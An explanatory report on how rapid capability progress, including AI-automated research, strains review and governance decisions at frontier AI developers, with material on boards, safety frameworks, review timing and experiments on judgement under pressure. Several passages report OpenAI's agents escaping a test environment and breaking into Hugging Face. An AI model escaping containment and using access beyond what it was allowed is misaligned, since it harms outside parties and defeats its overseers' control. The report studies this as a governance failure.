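# How rapid capability progress affects governance decisions at frontier AI developers

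## Who makes the decisions at a frontier AI developer

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. Frontier developers include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind; Meta; and xAI, which is now part of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX. At each company, a few executives and directors decide whether to train a stronger model, whether staff may use it, whether customers get it, and when to stop.

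In its November 2026 statement *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI described capabilities as "rapidly accelerating" and wrote that its ability to understand, align and secure the models had to stay ahead. One worry is that when capabilities improve this fast, the people in charge may make worse decisions, because they have less time to check, more at stake and rivals close behind.

Outcomes alone are poor evidence of how carefully a board made a decision, because luck also affects whether an approved model does harm. Outsiders can sometimes check how people reached the decision: whether test results existed when the chief executive signed off, whether anyone with the power to refuse had read them, and whether the company kept to rules it had written when nothing was at stake. Linking a lapse to speed is harder because it requires comparing the same company in a faster and a slower year, comparing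 several companies in the same year, or running an experiment in which people make the same choice with and without time pressure. There are only a handful of frontier developers, and capability has risen for as long as they have had safety rules, so nobody has seen how one applies those rules when capability is not rising. A fair test also has to count the times when leaders slowed down against their own interests.

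### What there is to decide

A governance decision, in the sense that matters here, is a choice by executives, directors or trustees about one of the following:

- Training: whether to begin, continue or put off a training run. Anthropic delayed the pretraining (the first, broad stage of training) of new advanced models by six weeks, and described the choice as independent of any safety incident, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that relays the American outlet TechCrunch.
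- Internal deployment: whether staff may use a model inside the company, often before anyone outside knows that it exists.
- Release: who gets the model, when, and behind which safeguards.
- Pausing or holding back. In 2026 OpenAI did both, pausing internal training and keeping back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra.
- Disclosure: what to tell staff, outside evaluators, governments and the public about a model's abilities or about an accident.
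- Who runs the company.

### Boards, parents and purposes

A board of directors is the group of people with legal authority over a company. Directors don't run the daily work, but they appoint and can dismiss the chief executive, so whoever picks the directors has indirect power over the chief executive. In an ordinary company, the shareholders pick the directors.

OpenAI's nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, has no shareholders and exists to serve a mission. It appoints every director of the business, OpenAI Group, and can remove any of them at any time. As of April 2026, though, all but one of the Foundation's directors also sat on the Group's board, so the Foundation's board was supervising a board made up of nearly the same people.

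OpenAI Group and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Anthropic must balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by its conduct, and its stated public benefit, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, an account of the prospectus for the company's planned share sale. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports that Anthropic warns investors it may delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of that benefit. But directors have wide discretion in how they strike the balance, and the warning does not commit Anthropic to doing either.

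OpenAI's directors have a stricter duty when they decide on safety and security than when they make other decisions. They must consider only OpenAI's mission, not stockholders' financial interests. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group of critics of OpenAI's restructuring, regards this duty as the most important of twenty concessions that the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained from the company.

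Developers also publish safety frameworks, which set out which capabilities call for which safeguards. Examples include OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Most are built around capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability that trigger stronger safeguards or a halt. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) counted twelve companies with such a framework. California now requires large developers to publish one and can fine them up to $1 million for each violation of it, although what counts as a violation remains legally unclear.

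### One release, from test results to the board

OpenAI has described its decision-making chain more fully than most developers, so this section uses Astra, a model OpenAI prepared for release in late summer 2026, as its example.

OpenAI staff first run automated evaluations, on which reaching a preset score suggests that the model may have reached a threshold, and compile the results into a Capabilities Report. OpenAI said it relies on automated tests partly because it is releasing models more often, with occasional slower, deeper studies to confirm the results. The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of senior staff from across the company. The panel can conclude that the model has or hasn't crossed a threshold, or ask for a deeper study, such as expert attempts to misuse the model or laboratory work by outsiders.

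OpenAI's early assessment was only that Astra might reach Critical, the higher of the company's two levels, in cybersecurity. After further evaluations, OpenAI placed Astra at that level in its 1 September post, *Path to Astra*. Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach it.

A second report describes how the model could cause severe harm, what safeguards are in place against it, and how much risk remains. The advisory group may recommend release, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose other conditions. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision and accepts whatever risk remains. That person also appoints the group's members and chair to renewable one-year terms, and can decide without the group, which OpenAI says has no ability to "filibuster".

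The Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the board, sits above the chief executive. Its members see the process, can demand reports and can review any decision, and the board may reverse a decision or order a different course. However, the written decision process doesn't require a launch to wait for the committee or the board. Directors can stop a launch if they hear of it early enough, but otherwise they can only reverse it afterward, when some of its consequences may be permanent.

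At OpenAI, any employee, including a tester, can raise concerns under a company policy, and the advisory group can object, but only the chief executive and the board can refuse a launch. Outside evaluators take part if they are available and OpenAI judges that the launch warrants it. The framework's fast track lets the advisory group take up a report urgently when a new danger develops quickly.

Some of this may change. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that by August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting the framework. In November OpenAI still named the same advisory group and board committee, but wrote only that they "may" review and oversee its determinations.

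### Training and internal use

Models used only inside the company have faced lighter requirements. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, every frontier model intended for outside users must go through the review chain. OpenAI's examples of internal models that must do so are agentic systems, which carry out long tasks on their own, and only those that substantially advance the frontier of capability. If the company's forecasts suggest that a model still in training could do severe harm before release, that model also comes under review, and staff choose a point in development at which to test it.

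At the lower level, High, OpenAI must secure a model against theft and intrusion during development, but most other protections become compulsory only before deployment. At the higher level, Critical, these are also compulsory during development. A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European law, covers the models it has released. It covers internal models only "in some cases", where the danger is that a model evades oversight.

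That order of priorities made sense while a model could do little damage before customers had it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This harm happened during the developer's testing, well before any launch decision.

OpenAI has since narrowed the gap. By November the company required one safety review before a model moved from research to internal deployment and another before it was released to customers, and it monitored every internal deployment in which a model uses tools. It also asked for stronger evidence of good behaviour during training. But the decision to start a training run still comes before the first review. Anthropic's policy of May 2025 was firmer on this point, at least in writing. The duties of its Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive in charge of carrying out the policy, included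 approving relevant training decisions as well as deployments.

### Who can say no today

| Developer | Who can dismiss the chief executive | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The board of OpenAI Group, whose directors the OpenAI Foundation appoints and can remove | The chief executive or a delegate; the board, by reversing the decision |
| Anthropic | The board; the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects and removes a majority of its members | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, under the May 2025 policy; the board, through its authority over both |
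| Google DeepMind | Google's management, since DeepMind is a unit of Google | Google's management; the published framework leaves the role of other bodies unclear |
| Meta | In practice nobody against the wish of Mark Zuckerberg, who holds most of the votes | Meta's leadership; almost no written role for the board |
| xAI/SpaceX | In practice nobody against the wish of Elon Musk, who holds most of the votes | Musk, as head of the company; the published rules are vague about who decides |

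Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company. As NDTV Profit notes, it cannot dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei. Trustees who wanted him gone would have to seat directors who agreed with them and then wait for those directors to vote. The power to seat directors gives the trust real but slow influence over the company's direction, and it would probably be of little use in stopping a launch planned for the following week.

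Under the structure in Anthropic's prospectus, its seven co-founders control 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters through a company in which each continuing founder has one vote. The comparison in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) holds only in part, because the founders' votes help elect only the minority of directors whom the trust does not choose. Even if the founders voted together, they could not fill most of the board.

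For Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, the answers about dismissal are based on who owns or votes the shares. The answers about releases are based on the companies' frameworks, which contain much less about governance than OpenAI's or Anthropic's, so those answers are less certain.

### Twelve frameworks, scored

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI assessed the twelve frameworks that companies had published after a 2024 summit in Seoul. They marked each framework against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. A mark of 0% meant that the company had not mentioned the point, 50% that it had covered it moderately, and 100% that it could hardly have done better. Firm commitments ("we will") earned higher marks than tentative ones ("we may consider"). One researcher first marked the criteria on identifying, analysing and treating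 risk, another marked those on governance, and two more reviewed every mark for consistency.

The scores were low, ranging from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Stelling and colleagues deliberately used a demanding standard, so the totals are less informative than the underlying pattern.

OpenAI received 90% on board oversight for the passage that lets the committee review decisions and the board reverse them. Naver, a South Korean internet company, also received 90%, because its framework gives the final decision to the board or its risk committee. Anthropic received 25% because its board approved the policy and received the reports but had no designated risk committee. The remaining nine companies scored 10% or below.

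Ten of the twelve developers scored 50% or higher on having a defined procedure for go or no-go decisions, so most had written down how management decides. Very few had written down who could overrule management. Seven scored 10% or less on having anyone whose job is to challenge the decision, and none promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

The board scores shouldn't be read as a ranking of companies. Naver scored 90% for its board but 10% overall. Anthropic scored 25% for its board but came first on governance as a whole, with 49%, largely because of its trust, its Responsible Scaling Officer and its protections for staff who speak up. Its board score is also out of date. Anthropic replaced the policy in February 2026, and its board now has a safety and risk committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a report on Anthropic's October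 filing for its share sale.

More fundamentally, these scores rate documents, and a company may do more or less than it writes down. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual published summary of a model's tests, although its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results. They also scored whether a company describes a process, not how good the process is, so a threshold set far too high could still earn full credit. Rankings also vary with the choices made in scoring. AI Lab Watch, another rating project that looks beyond the frameworks, put Google DeepMind well ahead of Meta (20% to 5%), while SaferAI put Meta one point ahead. SaferAI disclosed that it had helped write the framework of G42, an Abu Dhabi company that came third.

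OpenAI's 90% reflects the directors' right to reverse a decision. To assess the effect of speed, we would also need to know whether they have ever used that right and whether they had a week or an afternoon to review the test results, and the figure doesn't show either.

### Speed and its rivals as explanations

Rapid progress could lead a company to release a model after too little checking in several ways. Staff have less time to test the model and work out what the results mean. Leaders think they have more to win or lose, and a month's delay looks more damaging when competitors are close behind. They are also more tempted to keep information from outside evaluators and the company's own staff. Rules written for weaker models no longer fit, and someone has to rewrite them while a launch is waiting. The board may also have powers that it cannot use in time to affect the decision.

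But even if progress were slow, a company that needs investors' money would have a reason to launch, and a chief executive might keep things from directors by temperament. A founder with most of the votes, or a parent company whose board is nearly identical to its subsidiary's, would still be a weak check.

These explanations predict different things in some cases. If personality explains the decisions, the same person should behave in much the same way when little is changing. If company structure explains them, companies in the same race should differ according to who can dismiss whom. The effect of money is the hardest to isolate, since much of the investment arrives because the models are improving. Speed may also do most of its harm by making some older weakness more damaging.

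## Less time to check each model

Checking time is how long a developer needs to test a model, interpret the results and review the decision. Much of this is human work. Experts spend days trying to misuse the model, someone has to find out why a result looks odd, and the directors have to read the papers. This work doesn't speed up when a stronger model is due next month. It may well take longer, since a more capable model can do more things that raise concern and can work on each for longer.

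Suppose a team needs eight weeks to review each model. If a new model arrives every twelve weeks, the team finishes each review four weeks before the next model arrives. If one arrives every six weeks, the company builds eight or nine models a year and the team reviews six. The company could hire a second team or delay new models. Otherwise it has to shorten the reviews, so that executives have less evidence, or let them overrun, so that executives judge each new model using results from an earlier one.

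Experiments can test whether people judge worse when hurried. A simpler question to answer first is whether the time between models has shrunk faster than the time it takes to check one.

### How fast the models are improving

The best-known measure of pace comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Its "time horizon" is the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. For years this length doubled about every seven months, and Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) still gave that rate in February. In METR's revised series from early 2026, recent growth is closer to tenfold a year, or a doubling every three and a half to four months, compared with roughly threefold a year before 2024.

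The measure became less reliable just as the results became more striking. To estimate a model's time horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model of early 2026, solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, and the newsletter Understanding AI pointed out that METR then had trouble putting an upper limit on the model's ability. The apparent acceleration might have been a statistical artefact. METR said in May that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. A board that asks how quickly the horizon is growing therefore gets the least reliable answer about the strongest models, the ones it has to decide on.

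Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many standard tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of capability and compared how well each curve predicted data it hadn't seen. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Epoch attributed this to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The best index score by a public model has since risen fairly steadily, by about 14 points a year on Epoch's figures. So there is good evidence that public models began to improve faster in about 2024, but much less evidence that they have sped up again since.

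New leading models arrive quickly. The AI blogger thezvi found that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led in November with 65 points on the index kept by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had 60, Claude Opus 5.5 had 59 and GPT-6 Astra had 57. Astra and Opus 5.5 had both come out in September, and each had led or shared the lead at some point that month.

Customers see only some of the models that developers train. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training one unreleased model in July 2026, another in August to September, and a third in September to October. That is roughly one every month or two, and each may require a decision about internal deployment.

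### What happens during a six-week review

If task length doubles every *T* months, it grows by a factor of 2 to the power *t*/*T* in *t* months. With a doubling every four months, task length grows by a factor of 1.27 during a six-week review (about 1.4 months) and by a factor of 1.68 between quarterly board meetings.

| Time that passes | Growth if task length doubles every 4 months | Growth if it doubles every 7 months |
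|---|---|---|
| Six-week review | 1.27 times | 1.15 times |
| Three months between board meetings | 1.68 times | 1.35 times |
| Six months | 2.83 times | 1.81 times |

The same formula also gives the time available for a decision. If the directors want to decide before the frontier has moved more than 10% beyond the models they have results for, they have 29 days with a doubling every seven months. With a doubling every four months, they have 17 days, which is hardly enough time to call a meeting and circulate the papers.

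A finished model mostly doesn't improve while people test it. Better software around it can get more out of it, but its basic abilities stay the same. Six-week-old results may be fine for deciding whether to release that model. The 1.27 figure applies to the models that come after it. It matters when the board is deciding whether to start the next training run, or whether last quarter's risk assessment still covers the model that staff began using on Monday.

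Progress is also less smooth than the formula implies. According to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, that model brought more than eight months of improvement in about two. The jump may have come from the model's unusually large size, in which case progress could slow again with later models, and Anthropic's own benchmarks may have overstated it. Still, a board that had planned for steady progress would have found its evidence suddenly out of date.

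Task length doesn't measure danger. METR's tasks are self-contained and easy to score. A model that can handle tasks 27% longer than its predecessor's may be no more dangerous, unless the extra ability takes it over a capability threshold. Nobody can predict from a doubling time when that will happen, which is a reason to test often rather than rely on the trend.

### How long outside reviews have taken

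In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, carried a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research and development. METR (2026) published a response on 8 May saying it did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion. By then Anthropic had built Mythos Preview, a considerably stronger model.

Part of the problem was limited evidence. Most tests of how well a model works on its own had become saturated, meaning that models scored too close to the maximum for the tests to measure further improvement. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic based its judgement mainly on a survey of 16 staff. The staff may have been right, but such a small survey is weak support for a claim about catastrophe, and outsiders can't repeat it.

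The next round took longer. Anthropic's August risk report covered its models as of 15 July. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) came out 113 days after that date, on 5 November. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models had been low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. The public therefore learned in November that a warning may have been due in July. If task length doubled every four months, it would have grown by a factor of about 1.9 over those 113 days.

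Anthropic probably heard some of this sooner, since METR's staff had been working at the company since August. Rapid progress caused only part of the delay. METR's main study of Anthropic that autumn had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), and a larger team might have finished earlier. A wait of three or four months is ordinary for a careful outside review, but it did more harm here because Anthropic finished two more models in the meantime.

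Staff inside a company can be slow too. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) describes the run-up to the break-in at Hugging Face, drawing on a brief by a scientific panel that the UN General Assembly set up. OpenAI's engineers noticed some of their agents' unauthorised traffic in May but did not grasp its wider significance until an audit in July. They had full access and no deadline, so calendar time can't have been the only thing they lacked. Nobody had followed up the early signal, which is easier to imagine in a company with a new model to attend to every few weeks, although the dates alone don't prove that this was the reason.

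Transformer's *A deal not worth making* noted that Yoshua Bengio, Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl published an early update to the *International AI Safety Report*, which summarises the evidence on AI safety, because progress was too fast for a yearly report to keep up with.

### Faster ways of checking

Developers can reasonably reply that checking can speed up too. OpenAI already relies on automated tests, partly because it releases models more often. A computer can run thousands of test questions overnight and repeat them for every new version. Staff can also test checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training, so that much of the work is done by the time training ends. OpenAI's framework lets staff choose when during development to test some models.

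Both methods save time. Testing checkpoints works best when the last stages of training change the model little, and someone still has to confirm that the finished model behaves like the checkpoint. This method helps outsiders only if the developer gives them the checkpoints.

Automated tests become less informative as models grow strong enough to pass most of them. According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic wrote in its August risk report that its most concrete task-based evaluations had begun to saturate, and this lowered its confidence in its own assessment. A company in that position can run its tests in an afternoon but learn very little. It has to write harder tests or go back to surveys, interviews and expert judgement, all of which are slow.

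A developer can also assign more people to checking models. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the documented working weeks the company's researchers spent on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September, the largest absolute increase of any major research area. Some of the increase came from new hires and some from researchers who moved from other areas. This is decent evidence that checking capacity can grow, but the figure covers all safety research, not just testing models before a decision. Growth also picked up markedly after the Hugging Face incident, so the extra people came partly in response to a failure.

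### When AI does part of the research

Automated AI research, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors, could widen the gap between how fast developers build models and how fast they can check them. Building is easy to automate because an agent can try a change, see whether a score goes up and try again. Some safety testing works the same way, but a score can't determine whether a strange result matters or whether a remaining risk is acceptable, and a director can't hand that decision to the model under review.

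People in the field disagree about how much of this is new. *When AI Builds AI*, by Newman, Khan and colleagues, describes a July 2025 workshop where some experts expected rapid acceleration and a loss of human understanding and control, while others saw the use of AI in research as a mundane extension of existing software tools. Developers have since published figures. Anthropic's September 2026 index rated Claude as "leading" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, though Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. OpenAI estimated that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents succeeded at 79% of the work of monitoring training runs but only 25% of the work of writing the code that serves models to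 users.

Such figures don't measure speed. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that code per engineer per day had risen to eight times its former level, but that this almost certainly overstated the real gain. In an experiment in early 2025, open-source developers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they used AI. When METR (2026) repeated the experiment with later tools, returning developers were about 18% faster, with a margin of error from 38% faster to 9% slower, and new recruits were about 4% faster. METR suspected that the true gain was larger, because the developers and tasks with the most to gain were dropping out of the experiment. Developers' own estimates of their speed-up are an even worse measure, and METR found them quite unreliable.

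Anthropic said in the public version of its August risk report that AI had sped up its research less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version was less definite. The private version's central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the overall speed-up exceeded two. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR thought the public version understated the acceleration overall.

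The fullest outside study so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data, including test scores for unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but said the true figure could be nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Scores on Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it.

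If the estimate is right, a six-week review now spans about as much progress as an eleven-week review did before October 2025. This would be true even if Anthropic had not shortened any tests.

There are several reasons to be cautious about the number. Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave METR figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4, as Bot Mutiny reported. The index covers tasks that are easy to verify and may exaggerate real improvement, and the years before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR also acknowledged that its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to read much of the data. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a reply printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development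 Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check but argued that the details would provide "a roadmap for others to go faster". He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, tried to estimate how much faster the researchers themselves must be working. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) treats a model's capability as the product of training compute and the efficiency of the methods. Cotra reasons that growth in compute has not sped up, so for overall progress to double its pace, methods must have improved at more than twice the old rate, perhaps two to three times. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress in methods rises with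 the square root of labour, so the gain in labour must be the square of two to three, or four to nine times. Good ideas also get harder to find as people use them up, so Cotra settles on roughly ten times.

Cotra compares the researchers to people who live through ten days for every day that passes for an outside tester or a director. In informal polls, Anthropic staff put their own gain at about twelve times, but METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, so the agreement may be a coincidence. Cotra's comparison probably overstates the difficulty for a board, which has to judge the models rather than the research. The models are still improving about twice as fast, not ten times, because experiments need computers as well as ideas. Staff also told METR that research advanced mainly through people working with AI help rather than AI working alone, so there are still researchers who can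 be told to wait.

The estimates changed while people had to act on them. The release document for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, and the one for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. METR's estimate of 1.9 came about six weeks after the first, as thezvi observed in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Some of the rise came from adding newer unreleased models to the data, so it doesn't mean that research sped up by a quarter in six weeks. The version of Anthropic's scaling policy effective from July includes a threshold at which overall progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. METR's estimate, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, is too uncertain to show whether the company has reached that threshold. Anthropic wrote in its share-sale filing that it "may imminently meet" it, and Cotra thinks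 it already has. McCandlish promised the company's own analysis within weeks.

### Publishing time to build and time to check

To make the gap visible, Rosenbacke and colleagues want developers to publish how long each new generation of system took to build, from the start of training to readiness for release, and how long an independent team with full access took to check it. Before starting, the team would define the scope of its review, which would cover what the system can now do, what people can no longer trust it with and what remains unexplained. They call the second figure "time to check" rather than "time to understand" because a review with a fixed scope can be finished, and understanding a system may never be.

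Their larger concern is what they call review debt, which means training or deploying a new generation of models before anyone has properly assessed the open questions and incidents from the last. So each developer would also publish a rule in advance stating what it must finish before the next big step. The two figures would show pressure building, and the rule would determine when the developer must pause. They don't claim that checking must take less time than building, or that a bad ratio means a company has lost control.

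The rule is the better half of the proposal. The figures give the time it takes to build a model but not the interval between models, a flaw that Rosenbacke and colleagues don't fully deal with. Suppose each model takes nine months to build and eight weeks to check. A single review team could keep up if the company built one model at a time. If the company built several in parallel and finished one every six weeks, the team would fall behind, as the made-up team did above. A developer would need to publish the interval as well. The rule would catch the problem even without that figure, provided that the company wrote the rule strictly.

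Companies could also manipulate the figures by starting the building clock late, narrowing the scope of the review or declaring it complete when the team is still puzzled. Rosenbacke and colleagues foresee this and want an outside supervisor to keep the clocks, with access to the raw logs and no deadline set by the company. Until such a supervisor exists, they would let developers keep the clocks themselves and publish their definitions, so the version they ask for now has the least protection against manipulation. The figures also create a perverse incentive, because a company that wants to look well organised may press its reviewers to finish sooner.

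They present publication as low-risk, since it discloses how a company governs itself rather than what its models can do. That seems too optimistic about the building clock. If a company published the length of its training runs for each generation, competitors could learn something about how quickly it is progressing, and Anthropic withheld much of METR's evidence to avoid helping competitors. They would learn far less from a figure for checking time.

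Neither clock would have recorded the two months between OpenAI's first sign of trouble in May and its audit in July, because nobody had begun a review in May. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest also recording the time from a significant warning to an adequate assessment of it. Directors would probably learn more from a list of warnings still open, with the date of each, than from either clock. They could read it in the time they have and, before approving the next model, see what nobody had yet checked.

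## What experiments show about judgement under time pressure, high stakes and secrecy

A shorter review leaves directors with less evidence, and they may use that evidence less well because they are hurried, because the stakes are high, or because each of them knows something the others don't. Psychologists and economists have run experiments on all three problems, mostly with students, and management researchers have interviewed executives in fast-moving industries. Their findings give less reason to worry about speed than one might expect, and more reason to worry about information that never reaches the whole group.

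### Choosing in four seconds

Experiments on time pressure usually give randomly chosen people less time to make the same choice. In an early version of *Tempus Fugit*, Kocher, Pahlke and Trautmann (2011) had 176 undergraduates in Amsterdam choose between pairs of gambles for real money. Some had a minute for each choice, far more than they needed, while others had four seconds. The typical choice took nearly six seconds without pressure and about two and a half seconds or less with it.

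When the students could only win money, time pressure made little difference. Offered a sure sum or a gamble worth the same on average, they took the sure sum 74% of the time when they had a minute to decide and 72% when they had four seconds. When they could only lose money, time pressure made them more cautious. They accepted the sure loss 47% of the time with a minute and 60% with four seconds.

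When gambles mixed gains and losses, time pressure made students more timid in one set of choices and more reckless in another. In the first set, the option with the better average carried a single conspicuous loss. For example, students could take a 75% chance of winning €8 with a 25% chance of losing €6, or play safe and win either €2 or €4. Hurried students played safe more often, by 17 percentage points. In the second set, the option with the worse average carried a single conspicuous gain. For example, students could take a 15% chance of winning €8 with an 85% chance of losing €17, or lose either €11 or €14. Hurried students took this bad gamble more often, by 25 points. Kocher and colleagues suggest that people in a hurry fall back on a rule of thumb and pick whatever gives them the best chance of finishing above zero. The final article by Kocher, Pahlke and Trautmann (2013) reports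 the same pattern in two experiments.

A later and much larger study, *The effect of fast and slow decisions on risk taking* (Kirchler, Andersson and colleagues, 2017), tested more than 1,700 people in three countries and found instead that hurried people took more risks with losses. It compared a seven-second limit with a compulsory wait, which may explain part of the disagreement. Time pressure does seem to change people's choices, but these experiments don't show which way it would push the board of a developer that thinks it is losing to its competitors and sees a risky launch as its one chance to finish ahead.

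Half the students in the Amsterdam experiment also saw each gamble's average value on the screen. This moved their choices between mixed gambles towards the better option by about 12 points, whether or not they were hurried. But students who saw the averages still took the bad gamble more often under time pressure (41% of the time) than without it (10%). A clear one-page summary of the risks would probably help a hurried board too, without making up for the lost time.

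Directors have days or weeks, and they seldom face a fixed deadline. More often, the company loses something with each week of delay. The difference matters because a board, unlike a student with four seconds, can decide that another week is worth the loss. Hausfeld and Resnjanskij (2017) designed an experiment around this kind of pressure, in which every second of thought cost the participant money. They predicted that a higher cost would lead to faster and worse choices, where "worse" meant less consistent with the person's own preferences.

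### Eight computer firms

Studies of executives at work are more informative about decisions that take months. *Making Fast Strategic Decisions in High-Velocity Environments* (Eisenhardt, 1989) examined eight microcomputer firms in 1984 and 1985, soon after IBM had entered the market. Her team interviewed each chief executive and their direct reports, then reconstructed how the firm had made one or two big decisions, such as whether to develop a new product. Four firms took 2.8 months on average to decide, while the other four took 14.

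The fast firms were still thorough. Their executives followed more figures on bookings, cash and engineering progress than the slow firms' executives did, and met two or three times a week to review them. They compared up to four options at once. The four slow firms considered two, and three of them turned to the second only after the first had failed. The chief executive of every fast firm also relied on an experienced adviser. At the firm Eisenhardt calls Triumph, the team had no such person, so the chief executive hired a 55-year-old consultant.

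The teams also differed in how they ended arguments. In the fast firms everyone had a say, and if they still disagreed, the chief executive decided, often together with the executive responsible for that area. The slow teams tended to wait for agreement or for a deadline, and then chose in a rush when the deadline came. Alpha's chief executive worked alone on one product idea for most of a year. His team rejected it less than a month before the annual meeting, and he chose another product that nobody had seriously analysed. At Omicron, the board pressed for a strategy after long delays, and the chief executive picked one he had never discussed with anyone there. A developer that argues about a safeguard for a year and settles the matter in launch week would repeat Omicron's mistake, even if its process looks slow from outside.

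Sales were rising at all four fast firms. Of the slow firms, one went bankrupt and another lost 30% of its sales in the following year. Eisenhardt called the evidence linking speed to performance "tenuous" and warned that snap decisions by an impulsive chief executive might be fatal. The study covered only eight firms, and good management could easily explain both the speed and the sales.

There are other reasons for caution in applying this to AI. These firms suffered when they launched too late, and nobody counted the harm to outsiders from launching too early. Sales and cash figures are quick to collect and easy to read, but safety test results often aren't. Even Eisenhardt's fast firms took between six weeks and four months to decide, so a board that gets a new model every six weeks would have to decide faster than most of them.

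### Larger stakes

Economists often assume that higher stakes make people try harder and so do better. In the 2005 version of *Large Stakes and Big Mistakes*, Ariely, Gneezy and colleagues tested this with 87 residents of a rural town in India, who played six games of memory, dexterity and problem-solving. Chance determined whether the top prize for each game was 4, 40 or 400 rupees. The largest prize was close to what an average person in rural India spent in a month.

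| Top prize per game | Share of possible winnings earned | Share of games played to the top standard |
|---|---|---|
| 4 rupees | 35% | 26% |
| 40 rupees | 37% | 22% |
| 400 rupees | 20% | 6% |

In one game, players had to fit nine metal quarter-circles into a frame. A quarter of those playing for the smallest prize and a third of those playing for the middle prize did so within two minutes, but nobody playing for the largest prize did. However, each group had only about 29 people, and when the six games were considered separately, performance clearly dropped in just three.

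Another experiment, with 24 students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, compared a task that needed mainly effort with one that needed thought. When the top prize was $300 instead of $30, the students were faster at pressing two keys in turn but worse at finding two numbers that add to ten. An audience also worsened performance. Thirty-nine people at the University of Chicago solved an average of 1.16 anagrams out of three in private and 0.67 when they stood and worked in front of the others. Ariely and colleagues published the final article in 2009.

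The effect looks weaker in a larger replication. Macera (2025), in *The roles of selection and practice in mitigating negative responses to high-powered incentives*, gave the adding task to 293 students in Chile, for prizes of up to about $300. The 144 students who came without knowing the task scored 6% lower with the larger prize, a difference that could easily be chance. Students who had answered an advertisement asking whether they were fast at adding scored 12% higher with the larger prize. Others, who had up to twenty minutes to practise, scored 9% higher with it.

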